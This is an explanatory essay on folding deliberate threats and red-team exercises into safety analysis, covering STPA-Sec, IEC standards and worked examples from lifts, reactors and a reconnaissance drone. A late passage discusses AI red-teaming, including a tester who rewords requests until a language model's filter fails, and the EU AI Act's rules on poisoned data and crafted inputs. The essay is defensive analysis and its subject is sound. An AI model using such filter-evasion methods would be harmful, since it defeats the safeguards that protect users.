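# Using deliberate threats and red-team exercises in safety analysis

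## What are threats, hazards, red teams and safety requirements, and how do they connect?

Safety analysis is the part of engineering that works out how a system could cause harm and sets requirements to prevent it. It has traditionally dealt with accidents, in which parts wear out, operators make mistakes, or components that each work well enough fail to work together. Red-teaming, in which a group plays the enemy to find weaknesses, developed separately in military war games and later in computer security. Both apply when someone might deliberately cause the harm that safety analysis tries to prevent. A safety analyst can tell a red team which outcomes must never happen, so the team knows what is worth attacking, and the red team can test whether the safeguards hold against someone trying to defeat them. Analysts have tried the combination at nuclear plants, on the design of a weapon system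 and in a wargame against an AI-run drone swarm.

### The safety vocabulary

An ordinary passenger lift is enough to introduce the terms.

A *loss* is an outcome the stakeholders refuse to accept. For the lift, the loss is an injured passenger. Leveson and Thomas (2018) also include damaged property, pollution, a failed mission, leaked information and a ruined reputation in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This method models a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. In STPA, the stakeholders must choose which outcomes count as losses before the analysis begins.

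A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. A lift car moving with its doors open is a hazard. Usually nobody is standing in the doorway and nothing happens, so *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, separates hazard states, where no loss has occurred yet, from loss states. Engineers can still prevent the loss while the system is in a hazard state. Leveson and Thomas limit hazards to states that designers can control. The number of people a nuclear plant might kill depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which engineers don't control. They do control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

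A hazard has to be a state that designers want the system never to enter. People often wrongly include a broken door sensor and a lift car between floors in lists of hazards. The broken sensor is a cause of a hazard and comes later in the analysis. A lift car between floors could lead to harm, but a lift has to pass between floors to be useful.

Inverting the hazard gives a *safety constraint*, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard. For example, the car must not move while its doors are open. Some constraints apply when prevention has already failed. If the car does move with its doors open, something must detect this and stop the car. Leveson and Thomas leave particular solutions out of the constraints because naming one this early tends to exclude better ones.

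A *safety requirement* is a testable statement, assigned to a part of the system, that enforces a constraint. An example is "The door controller shall cut power to the motor within 0.2 seconds of a door contact opening" (the figure is invented), which an inspector can check by timing the cutoff. The requirements in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) include interface changes, timing limits, confirmation steps and procedures for staff. A requirement also needs a reason, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes as a concrete trace back to a hazard and a loss. With that trace, an engineer who wants to drop the 0.2-second rule in ten years can see which injury it is meant to prevent.

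*Hazard analysis* is the systematic search for hazards and their causes that leads to these requirements. For the lift, an analyst would take each command the controller can give (open, close, move, stop) and work out when giving it, or failing to give it, would leave the car moving with open doors. The search also has to cover accidents in which no component fails. Leveson and Thomas cite one such case, the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose descent engines had to shut down at touchdown. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements, so the software registered a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface.

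### What changes when somebody means harm

These definitions do not depend on intent. If a door sensor sticks, the car moves with its doors open whether the cause is corrosion or tampering. Intent does, however, change how the causes behave.

A *threat* is a person or group able and willing to cause a loss on purpose, together with their means. An example is a dismissed maintenance contractor who has kept the key to the lift's machine room. Computer security uses the word more broadly. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, and its definition of *threat source* includes situations that accidentally trigger a weakness.

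A *threat scenario* is a concrete account of who attacks, with what access, by what steps, and which hazard results. For example, the contractor enters the machine room at night and leaves the lift in a maintenance mode that ignores the doors, so the car can move with them open. NIST's *threat scenario* is similar, a set of events tied to a source and partly ordered in time, but it can end before a hazard results, and the hazard is a safety analyst's main concern.

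Unlike faults, attacks happen at a time someone chooses. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995) gives the best-known version of this contrast. Most engineers program Murphy's computer, which has to keep working despite random errors, while security engineers program Satan's computer, where an opponent interferes at will. Schneier's foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes an adversary who wants things to fail repeatedly, "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time".

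A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much for safety. Suppose two independent safeguards each keep the lift from moving with open doors, and each is out of order one day in a thousand. Chance puts both out of order on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. The general rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and for independent faults the last factor is still one in a thousand. If a contractor has disabled the first safeguard and knows how to disable the second, that factor moves close to one. What remains is the chance that such a contractor exists and makes the attempt, and no maintenance record contains that number. Leveson and Thomas make a related point about failure probabilities in general: analysts can calculate them only for events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and neither software nor people meet that condition.

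Probability calculations can also fail for accidents. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the valves that should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, so the same failure created the hazard and disabled its safeguard. Nobody planned this coupling, but an attacker deliberately looks for such couplings.

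Attackers also repeat what works. One of Britain's largest banks used to store each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without linking the PIN to the account number. As Anderson and Needham recount, a thief found he could change the account number on his own card and withdraw a stranger's money with his own PIN. A scratch on the magnetic stripe would almost never turn one valid account number into another, but the thief could do it whenever he liked, and he taught other people how.

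Attackers also adapt to new safeguards, unlike physical hazards such as corrosion. For example, when satellite broadcasters used an over-the-air signal to switch off the cards of customers who had stopped paying, pirates fitted decoders with a chip that blocked the signal.

Coordinated attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025 had several of these features at once. They struck 30 wind and solar installations and a large combined heat and power plant during the heating season. The following August, CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency team, disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heat and power plant through a private mobile-network connection. Investigators had not seen this route before and needed more than three months to work it out. Chance does not explain the new route into the second plant, although a winter storm could also have hit 30 sites in a day.

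If attackers are this hard to predict, it makes sense to start the analysis with the system instead. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, focus on how the system's structure let it drift into a vulnerable state, rather than on the threat. Leveson (2020) goes further and proposes a single definition to cover both safety and security. Even analysts who don't accept that definition can follow the practical advice to write down losses and hazards before imagining attackers.

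### What a red-team exercise is, and what it is not

A *red-team exercise* is a planned test in which a team acts as the adversary against a system or its design. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American simulations in the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. The lift's owner might close it to passengers and hire a team to act out the contractor's scenario. The exercise would test whether the team can get into the machine room and, if they leave the doors bypassed, whether anybody notices before morning. A team can also work from the drawings before the lift is built.

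People often confuse a red-team exercise with a *penetration test*. According to the Center for Internet Security (CIS), penetration testing goes one step beyond automated scanning, which only lists known weaknesses. A penetration tester exploits those weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get, but the work still starts from weaknesses in the technology. CIS describes red-team exercises as covering the full range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences. NIST similarly describes a *red team exercise* as an attempt to compromise the organisation's mission under realistic conditions. According to NIST's guidance, reproduced in ATO Pathways' *ca 8.2*, red teams may use email, telephone calls and looking over somebody's shoulder, while penetration testing may take place mostly in a laboratory. For the lift, a penetration tester would probe the remote maintenance connection,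 while a red team might ring the caretaker and ask for the key.

A *benchmark* is a test with no opponent. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI benchmarks as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks, whereas a red team can fit its attacks to the particular system it is testing. A benchmark for lifts would be the same forty checks on every lift in the country, which would let an inspector compare one lift with another. Red-team results are much harder to compare. Bengio and colleagues report that what a team finds can depend on its make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools available to the AI model under test.

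### The cycle in six steps

Leveson and Thomas start with losses and work towards scenarios, which they suggest using to define test cases and test plans. Majumdar and colleagues start with a red team's findings, which they want organisations to track, rank by risk, fix and check again. Together, the two approaches form a six-step cycle in which each step produces a document that the next one needs.

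| Step | Document handed on | For the lift |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name losses and hazards | A short list of hazards, each with the losses it can cause and the constraint that prevents it | Car moves with doors open; a passenger is injured |
| 2. Derive threat scenarios | A set of scenarios, each ending in a listed hazard | Former contractor with a key leaves the doors bypassed |
| 3. Choose which to exercise | An exercise plan with the chosen scenarios, the limits on the team and the test of success | Night-time attempt, no passengers, motor isolated |
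| 4. Run the exercise | A log of what the team tried, how far it got and who noticed | Caretaker hands over the key; the bypass stays on until morning |
| 5. Trace findings to requirements | A revised list of requirements, with each change linked to a finding and a hazard | New requirement: the controller shall block passenger calls while the bypass is on |
| 6. Repair and retest | A record of the repair and of the second attempt | Team tries the old route again, then looks for a new one |

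Step 2 can use STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA that counts deliberate attack among the causes of a hazard. Analysts use the record from step 6 to update the list of hazards and scenarios. They can also use it as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Without step 1, the team finds attacks without knowing their consequences. It may report a dozen ways into the building's computer network, but the owner can't tell which could injure a passenger and which would only let an intruder read the cleaning rota. Repairs then tend to address whichever attack looked most impressive. Majumdar and colleagues criticize exercises that treat the number of clever "gotcha" discoveries as the goal.

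Without a red-team exercise, nobody tests the requirements against an adversary. The lift's 0.2-second rule is a good requirement, and the lift might pass its inspection every year. But the rule takes effect when a door contact opens, and the maintenance bypass makes the controller ignore the contacts, so the contractor can produce the hazard without the lift ever failing the inspector's test. Anderson and Needham found the same kind of gap in a prepaid electricity meter. Its designers had protected the amount of credit on the token that customers bought, but not the tariff code. Forgers could make tokens with a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost for ever. Repeated tests of the credit protection would not have revealed this.

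A break after step 4 is easier to overlook, because the team has delivered its report and somebody has probably changed the lock. But the bypass is still there for anyone who gets in another way. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming merely performative when no process turns its findings into verified fixes. They also want organisations to check that a fix does not introduce a new problem, which can easily happen in a safety system. If the owner's engineers make the lift stop at the slightest flicker from a door contact, they will deal with the threat from the contractor but will also trap passengers between floors. That is a hazard too if the building is on fire, so it belongs on the list in step 1.

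## When must a safety analysis consider deliberate attack, and should safety and security be analysed together?

In the past, safety engineers commonly had explicit instructions to leave malicious action out of their work, according to the *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), a guide from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. The main standards now address malicious action, but they differ in how much they require and in whether the same people should analyse accidents and attacks.

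### The general rule in IEC 61508

The broadest rule is in IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment working correctly. Engineers who follow it identify hazards, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, compare the result with an acceptable level of risk, and redesign the system or add safeguards where the risk is too high. Standards committees for process plants, railways and cars have adapted this procedure.

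*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a critical commentary, quotes clause 7.4.2.3. Analysts "shall" determine hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they "should" carry out a security threat analysis. In an IEC standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Clause 7.5.2.2 also recommends a vulnerability analysis from which to specify security requirements.

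The commentary uses a chemical reactor to show how an intruder can undermine a safety analysis. The intruder can create a hazard directly, by letting in so much reactant that the reactor overheats. The intruder can also make a rare hazard frequent. If the designers expected overheating once a year and an intruder causes it every day, the vessel may wear out early and the analysis no longer holds. Finally, the intruder can block the temperature readings that should trigger a shutdown. An analyst who considered only faults would already have listed overheating, but with the wrong frequency and with a safeguard that an intruder can disable.

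Because the clause uses "should" for the threat analysis, analysts can decide against one and still conform to the standard. Suppose the reactor's analysts record that a former employee could plausibly reach the shutdown controller. They have done what the clause requires, even if nobody has worked out how the former employee would get in or which safeguards would fail. In the six-step cycle, the clause requires part of step 1 and only recommends step 2, so a red team would have a hazard but no scenario. The rest of the standard adds little. Part 2, on hardware, has no security clause, and Part 3, on software, only calls for the safety manual to describe any security measures the developers have taken.

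Hazard analysts decide whether an attack is "reasonably foreseeable", but they may know little about attacks. A note to the clause refers them to a definition of foreseeable *misuse*, but the standard's other notes on the clause offer no comparable test for malice. What is foreseeable also changes with time. The IET describes attacks that at first need the resources of a state and later, sometimes very soon, need only a program that a beginner can download. A month before the Polish attacks, an analyst could reasonably have missed the new route into the second heat and power plant.

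The clause refers to malevolent action in general, so analysts need only foresee that somebody might want to disable a safeguard, not how they would do it. In December 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of Triton, malware aimed at a make of industrial safety controller used around the world. An operator of such a controller can't now call an attack on it unforeseeable, even if the next attacker gets in by a different route.

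Voting on Part 1 of the standard's third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, so the 2010 edition still applies. The new edition confines its security requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers mainly to IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, for the rest. The voting draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went a little further, calling protective measures "essential" in every relevant phase of a system's life once an assessment had found a foreseeable cyber risk. The 2026 summary of the scope omits that sentence.

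In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022), Peter Ladkin, who chairs the German committee that follows the standard, told fellow safety engineers that an earlier draft had left cybersecurity "essentially completely" out. He blamed large companies manoeuvring over liability, and engineers with only a superficial knowledge of the subject.

### Stricter rules in particular industries

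IEC 61511, which covers process plants such as refineries, is firmer. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, point out that the 2016 edition added two security requirements, both worded with "shall". They apply to the safety instrumented system, the equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when the process goes out of bounds. Clause 8.2.4 requires a security risk assessment of this system, covering the threats, their consequences and likelihood, and any further risk reduction needed. Clause 11.2.12 requires the design to have the necessary resilience against the risks identified. The set of standards that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment.

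These clauses leave a lot to judgement too. The assessment must include the likelihood of an attack, for which nobody has a reliable figure. The standard also requires control over access to sensitive systems, but *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* finds no guidance on who should have that access. It gives the example of the plant's security guards, who can watch each other when they patrol in pairs but can't necessarily see what a partner is doing at a keyboard. Regulators sometimes fill in the detail. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive is adopting IEC 62443 as its benchmark for some major-hazard sites, according to *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) by the engineering company Capula.

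A rule that covers deliberate attack can still exclude the relevant attacker. IEC TS 63074 deals with security threats to the control systems that keep machinery safe. Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, concentrates on intentional malicious actions but excludes deliberate changes to wiring and the physical bypass of safeguards. A similar rule for lifts would cover someone who reached the door controller over a network, but not a contractor who wired around the door contacts by hand.

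Aviation comes closest to requiring a red team. DO-356A and its European equivalent, ED-203A, set out methods for airworthiness security, and the IET lists them among the standards that recognise a loss of security as a possible safety problem. The methods include *refutation*, in which evaluators try to defeat a protection, for example by penetration testing or by feeding it malformed data. Ordinary verification checks that a protection meets its specification, while refutation looks for ways to produce the unwanted behaviour anyway, and so might have caught the forged tariff codes in the prepaid electricity meter. Refutation is narrower than a full red-team exercise, as penetration testing generally is, and it needn't test whether anybody at the airline would notice an attack. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262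 requires communication between the people responsible for each.

For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses, including by tampering with training data or crafting inputs that cause errors. This is a requirement on the product, and the article does not specify how a developer should connect attacks to hazards. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models.

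It also doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

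### The case for one joint analysis

If an analysis has to cover attacks, the simplest approach is to study accidents and attacks together. The argument is that both arise from the same design flaws, so a constraint that keeps a reactor from overheating helps whether a valve sticks open or an intruder opens it. The same reasoning is behind both STPA-Sec and Leveson's single definition of safety and security.

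In *Inadequate risk analysis might jeopardize the functional safety of modern systems*, Hänninen, Hansson and colleagues tried a version of this on vehicles that carry material through an underground mine. An operator above ground can drive some of them over wired and wireless networks, so work can resume after blasting while dust and gas still keep people out. Engineers normally analyse each vehicle separately and ignore security. The researchers first did a preliminary hazard analysis under IEC 62061, a machinery safety standard. They then widened the system description to include people who might misuse the system and the places where they could interfere, such as wireless links, USB ports and maintenance connections. They "quite easily" found new hazards and new routes into hazardous states. The ordinary analysis had missed these because their root causes did not count as failures.

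This is good evidence that a safety analysis can miss hazards if it leaves out attackers, but it doesn't show how to include them. The researchers don't say how many new hazards they found. Their second analysis also took a wider view of the system as well as adding an adversary, so the wider view alone may have revealed some of the hazards, including accidental ones. Most importantly, they compared an analysis that considered attackers with one that didn't. Two separate teams in regular contact might have found the same hazards.

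Aircraft cockpit doors give a better argument for safety and security engineers working together. As the IET recounts, after the hijackings of 11 September 2001 airlines fitted doors that resist forced entry, with an override on the inside so that nobody could force a crew member to reveal an access code. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out and flew an Airbus A320 into the ground. Security engineers wanted to keep attackers out of the cockpit and safety engineers wanted two pilots in it, but the lock, working as designed, let one person defeat both aims. A shared list of hazards might have included "one person can exclude everybody else from the controls", although this is easy to write in hindsight. Even that list might not have led to a better door, because a way to unlock it from the ground would have given attackers a new target. Airlines responded by requiring two crew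 members in the cockpit at all times, but pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft before with a second person present.

A joint analysis also needs one scale for all its hazards. Hänninen and colleagues gave the attack-related hazards a safety integrity level, the grade that determines how rigorously engineers must build a safeguard. This let them rank all the hazards together and stay within a standard that certifiers accept. But IEC 62061 bases the level partly on the hazard's frequency and probability. Engineers have to guess these values for sabotage, and readers of the table can't distinguish the guess from an estimate based on a brake's maintenance records.

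### The case for two analyses with an interface

The IEC committee for industrial control asked whether to manage safety and security "in cooperation, integrated, or separate". It answered in a technical report, IEC TR 63069, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019). The report defines a safety domain and a security domain as the work that assigned people do under IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 respectively. Each domain has its own risk assessment within a higher-level assessment, and the report provides for analysing the trade-offs between safety and security. The IET similarly wants the two disciplines to work coherently within systems engineering but doesn't advocate merging them completely.

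One reason to analyse safety and security separately is that few people are good at both. Security engineers are used to imagining actions that would look irrational to a safety engineer, such as triggering a harmless alarm repeatedly until operators ignore it. Safety engineers know how functions fail and what happens to the process when they do.

Safety and security engineers also disagree about how quickly to make changes. A safety system may run for decades, and any change to it can introduce a new hazard, so its engineers want to consider each fix carefully. Security engineers want to fix a known weakness immediately. Putting both in one team doesn't remove this conflict, and one procedure for every change would be too slow for urgent patches or too hasty for shutdown logic. The same conflict affects standards. Hänninen and colleagues put the usual gap between editions of a safety standard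 at ten years, and for IEC 61508 it has already reached sixteen.

Safety improves when people talk openly about what went wrong, but a detailed list of ways to disable a shutdown system is useful to an attacker. One of the IET's principles is an open, learning culture with appropriate confidentiality. Separate teams make this easier, because security staff can keep the details of an attack route to themselves and tell the safety engineers which hazard it causes and which safeguards it defeats.

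If separate teams analyse safety and security, they need a way to resolve conflicts between their requirements. For example, a security team may want to encrypt the commands to a valve, but encryption adds a delay and another function that can fail when the valve has to close. Safety engineers may add a redundant controller, which gives attackers another target. Someone has to weigh these effects against each other. According to the IET, the two lines of management in many organisations meet only at a level so senior that the people there may lack the technical knowledge to do this.

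TR 63069 also defines a *security environment* as an area where all relevant countermeasures "are in place and effective". This definition could mislead a safety team into assuming that the security team has succeeded. The IET warns against treating security as a protective shell around an unchanged system, and advises engineers always to assume an adverse environment. The TR 63069 concept is compatible with this advice only if the security team tells the safety team when a countermeasure fails, and the safety team has planned for that.

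So far, there is little official guidance on the interface between safety and security analyses. TR 63069 contains no binding requirements, and Ladkin called it "awful". *Framework for safety and security*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a project begun in April 2025 to produce a successor with requirements. The IEC's *Lifecycle requirements for functional safety and security for IACS* (2020) was another attempt to coordinate safety and security work over a system's lifetime, but the IEC withdrew it in January 2025. An organisation that chooses separate analyses therefore has to design much of the interface itself.

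### Khlaaf's view: threat modelling within a safety assessment

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer writing for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes a different arrangement for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The paper defines safety work as preventing a system from harming the world around it, and security work as preventing the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. A threat can lead to a hazard, so a safety risk assessment can include *threat modelling*, the systematic search for ways to attack a system. Threat modelling can't replace the safety assessment, because a system can do harm when nobody is attacking it.

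Khlaaf's example is a language model whose biased answers harm some groups more than others. The users are honest and the model is working as built, so starting from attackers would give analysts no reason to look for the problem. Khlaaf similarly objects to borrowing security scores such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates how serious a weakness is, because an easily exploited flaw can score highly even if it can't hurt anybody.

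The argument that threat modelling can't replace safety analysis is convincing. Whether safety analysis can include threat modelling depends on how broadly the stakeholders define a loss. If they count only injuries and damage, the theft of confidential records falls outside the safety assessment and the organisation still needs a separate security analysis. Leveson and Thomas's broader definition includes leaked information, so a safety analysis that uses it can cover much more. Safety assessors would also need help from people who know how attackers work, because their profession long excluded deliberate attacks.

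The three positions are closer than they sound. The mine study is usually read as an argument for joint analysis, but it also fits Khlaaf's arrangement, since the researchers added threats to an existing safety procedure and took some of the countermeasures from security standards. The IET keeps safety and security as separate disciplines but wants them to design their measures together. Taken together, these positions suggest that both disciplines should share the hazard list, that security specialists should work out the attacks, and that they should report every attack they find to the people responsible for the hazard. None of these works compares a single team with two coordinated teams on the same system, so the choice between them rests on argument and experience.

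Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, the exercise tests how well an organisation detects and responds to a staged attack. In the AI work that Khlaaf criticises, testers probed a language model for harmful outputs, and developers later updated the model. Khlaaf considers this *boundary testing* or *stress testing*, which means trying extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways of failing. It is useful safety work, but calling it red-teaming may lead people to think the system's defences have been tested. The paper was posted as a preprint only in June 2026, but Khlaaf wrote it in March 2023, and its examples are models such as GPT-3.

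The objection is strongest when testers only try a wide range of prompts. It is weaker when a tester plays somebody who wants forbidden help and keeps changing the request until a filter fails, because that test has both an adversary and a defence. But it shows only whether the filter holds. In the lift example, overloading the car and pressing every button at once would be a stress test, and trying to make the controller move the car with its doors open would be an attack on one safeguard. Neither would test the caretaker or the night staff, as a full red-team exercise would.

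## How does an analyst get from a feared loss to a threat scenario?

The analyst starts with an outcome the stakeholders fear and reasons backwards to an attack that could cause it. In STPA-Sec, the analyst traces the commands and feedback that keep a system under control and looks for places where an adversary could interfere. An attack-fault tree splits one unwanted event into the attack steps and accidental failures that could cause it. STPA-Sec is mainly useful for finding scenarios, and attack-fault trees for comparing them.

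### Losses and hazards

A clear example of STPA-Sec is the analysis of a small reconnaissance drone's mission. The drone films enemy activity and sends the video to commanders, who use it to support other operations. *MISSION AWARE* (Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues, 2017) presents the analysis, and *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) describes the same mission and explains how the analysis began.

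The analysis began with a meeting the researchers call the War Room. An analyst led the discussion with two commanders who plan such missions and two of the drone's designers. The analyst asked what would make the mission fail and what people would do if some part of the drone stopped working. The commanders cared little about losing the drone, which was small and carried nothing of strategic value, as long as it had already sent its pictures. They worried about acting without the pictures or having to send people to look instead.

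The order of the losses reflects this. The loss of people or equipment because the drone's information was wrong or missing ranks first. The loss of classified technology or knowledge ranks second, and harm to civilians, personnel or valuable equipment from an out-of-control drone ranks third. The analysts derived three hazards from these losses: commanders get no information, they get wrong information, or the drone goes out of control somewhere unacceptable. They paired each hazard with the surroundings that would make it worst. Missing video does no harm over an empty field, but it can get people killed if the field conceals an ambush.

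Carter and colleagues conclude that the integrity of the drone's video feed should have top priority. An analyst who started with threats to the aircraft would probably have concentrated on keeping it in the air. The ranking depends on the mission as much as on the drone, so the same drone could need quite different protection on another job.

### The control structure and unsafe control actions

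The analyst next draws the system's *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. Each controller has a *process model*, which Leveson and Thomas define as the beliefs it uses to make decisions. A thermostat's process model may be a single temperature, while a pilot's includes where the aircraft is, where it is heading and what is underneath it.

The drone's structure has five levels. Mission planners choose the area to watch, a human pilot turns this into a flight plan, and the autopilot turns the plan into steering commands. The motors and camera carry these out in a physical environment that can disturb them. Feedback travels back up through the levels. Analysts can draw the diagram before anyone has chosen the hardware, because it shows that the autopilot sends steering commands but not which chip or radio carries them.

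Analysts then ask how each command could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this can happen, and the drone's analysts considered all four for every command. The table paraphrases their entries for two commands.

| How the command can be unsafe | Move a control surface | Send data |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Drone does not avoid a forbidden area | No information reaches the controller |
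| Given | Drone enters a forbidden area | Wrong information reaches the controller |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Drone fails to avoid the area | Information does not arrive when needed |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Drone strays into the area for a while | Information is inadequate |

According to the handbook, these four categories are provably complete. The proof covers only the categories, so analysts can still overlook the circumstances that make a command dangerous. Under the handbook's method, each entry therefore includes five things: the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The drone table mostly leaves out the context. "Drone enters a forbidden area" is a result, so a designer can't tell from it when the command is wrong. A fuller entry might read "The autopilot commands a left turn while the border is less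 than a kilometre to the left".

Analysts also keep an entry on the list even when a safeguard already exists. Leveson and Thomas justify this by saying that STPA is a worst-case analysis, and in the worst case the safeguard may not work. The rule suits security because an attacker may well target the safeguard first.

As with hazards, analysts invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint. For the steering command, the constraint is that control surfaces, the hinged parts that steer the aircraft, "shall only move upon receiving authentic commands" from the flight control system. The word "authentic" accounts for an adversary, since a surface must ignore even a well-formed command if someone else sent it. A constraint written with only accidents in mind might have said just that the surfaces must follow commands. Checking authenticity also helps with some accidents, such as radio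 noise that happens to resemble a command.

The constraint is still incomplete. A surface that never moves would satisfy it, so the drone needs another constraint for commands that don't arrive. Authentic commands can also be wrong. If the autopilot's position estimate is ten kilometres west of the drone's true position, its authentic commands will fly the drone into the forbidden area. Before an inspector could test the constraint, somebody would also have to define "authentic" and decide what a surface does after it rejects a command.

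### Looking for causes with an adversary in the loop

The last step is to work out how each unsafe control action could happen. Leveson and Thomas ask why a controller would give an unsafe command, and why a safe command might not take effect. In an accident analysis the answers include broken sensors, delayed signals and missing requirements. An analyst using STPA-Sec asks the same questions but also considers that someone may have caused these problems deliberately.

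An adversary can forge or block commands without touching the controller. The pilot can act correctly while the drone follows forged commands or receives no commands at all. The constraint on authentic commands addresses forgery, but it doesn't ensure that commands arrive.

Corrupted feedback is harder to notice, because the controller works properly and still makes a bad decision. Carter and colleagues give the example of an armed drone whose operator orders a strike on an area with friendly forces in it, because the sensors indicate that there are none. They point out that a simple denial-of-service attack, which overloads or blocks the operator's sensor so that it stops working, could be enough to cause this.

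The reconnaissance drone's GPS shows why analysts should separate missing feedback from false feedback. The drone's designers told Carter and colleagues that losing the GPS signal would not necessarily end the mission, because inertial navigation would take over. Bakirtzis and colleagues still count GPS as critical, because commanders need to know where each picture comes from. Both views can be right, because the drone can switch to its backup if it loses the signal, but it may keep using a false signal and send back clear video of the wrong place.

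An adversary can also alter the controller's model of the world more directly, for example by changing a stored map or an alarm limit. An attacker can do the same to human operators by setting off a harmless alarm until they ignore it. In all these cases, agreement between two sensors is weak evidence, because an attacker with access to both can make them agree.

To connect these causes to real equipment, Bakirtzis and colleagues compared the drone's components with public databases of known weaknesses and discarded entries that didn't apply. They followed each remaining weakness up through the control structure to a loss. This pointed to three subsystems: the GPS receiver, the radio and the camera. One trace runs from a weakness in the radio to the command to send data, then to the absence of information, then to the loss of people or equipment.

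To turn a trace like this into a threat scenario, an analyst has to add who attacks and what access they have. Part of this came from the War Room, where participants and analysts judged that denial of service was the most likely kind of attack, because an adversary would have little time to learn of a short tactical mission or prepare for it. A full scenario could therefore read: "An enemy unit that spots the drone, and has a transmitter but no inside knowledge, jams the video link. Commanders get no picture of the area and send a patrol into it."

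The drone study shows that the method can produce scenarios with a clear path to a loss, but it is weaker evidence that these are the right scenarios. The weaknesses matched to the GPS receiver came from the Android operating system, and the researchers kept them because a badly configured drone might share them. That is reasonable caution early in a design, but they didn't attack a drone to check. *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering* (Bakirtzis, Sherburne and colleagues, 2020) lists several standards that include this family of methods as a possible technique, among them DO-356A, the aviation security standard that provides for refutation.

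### What the extensions of STPA-Sec add

An enemy who only watches the drone's video can learn what the commanders are interested in without giving any commands or changing any feedback, so the control loop keeps working as designed. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) collects criticisms that STPA-Sec can overlook confidentiality and any exchange of data that doesn't directly control a process, and that it gives analysts little help in thinking of deliberate causes.

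STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017, combines STPA and STPA-Sec in one procedure. According to Yu and colleagues, it adds security constraints and maps the abstract control structure onto real components. The mapping matters because attackers have to attack components. A single arrow from the pilot to the drone may stand for a laptop, a radio and a relay, and an outsider may be able to reach only one of them. The same three researchers add in another paper, *An STPA-Based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020), that STPA-SafeSec addressed complaints about the lack of losses unrelated to safety.

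Their own extension, STPA-DFSec, replaces the control structure with a map of data flows. The map's basic unit is a function, such as checking, encrypting or transmitting data. Analysts ask how the system becomes vulnerable if a function doesn't run, or runs under the wrong conditions or at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, how other functions call it, its computing resources and its links.

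Yu and colleagues applied both methods to a system that unlocks a car with a smartphone. The data-flow analysis produced a counterpart to every STPA-Sec scenario, as well as some extra ones. In one of these, an attacker ties up computing resources so that data arrive too late. The data-flow prompts make this scenario harder to miss, but the researchers' claim that STPA-Sec cannot identify it seems too strong. Lateness is one of the four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and a careful analyst who asked why a command was late might well think of an overloaded processor.

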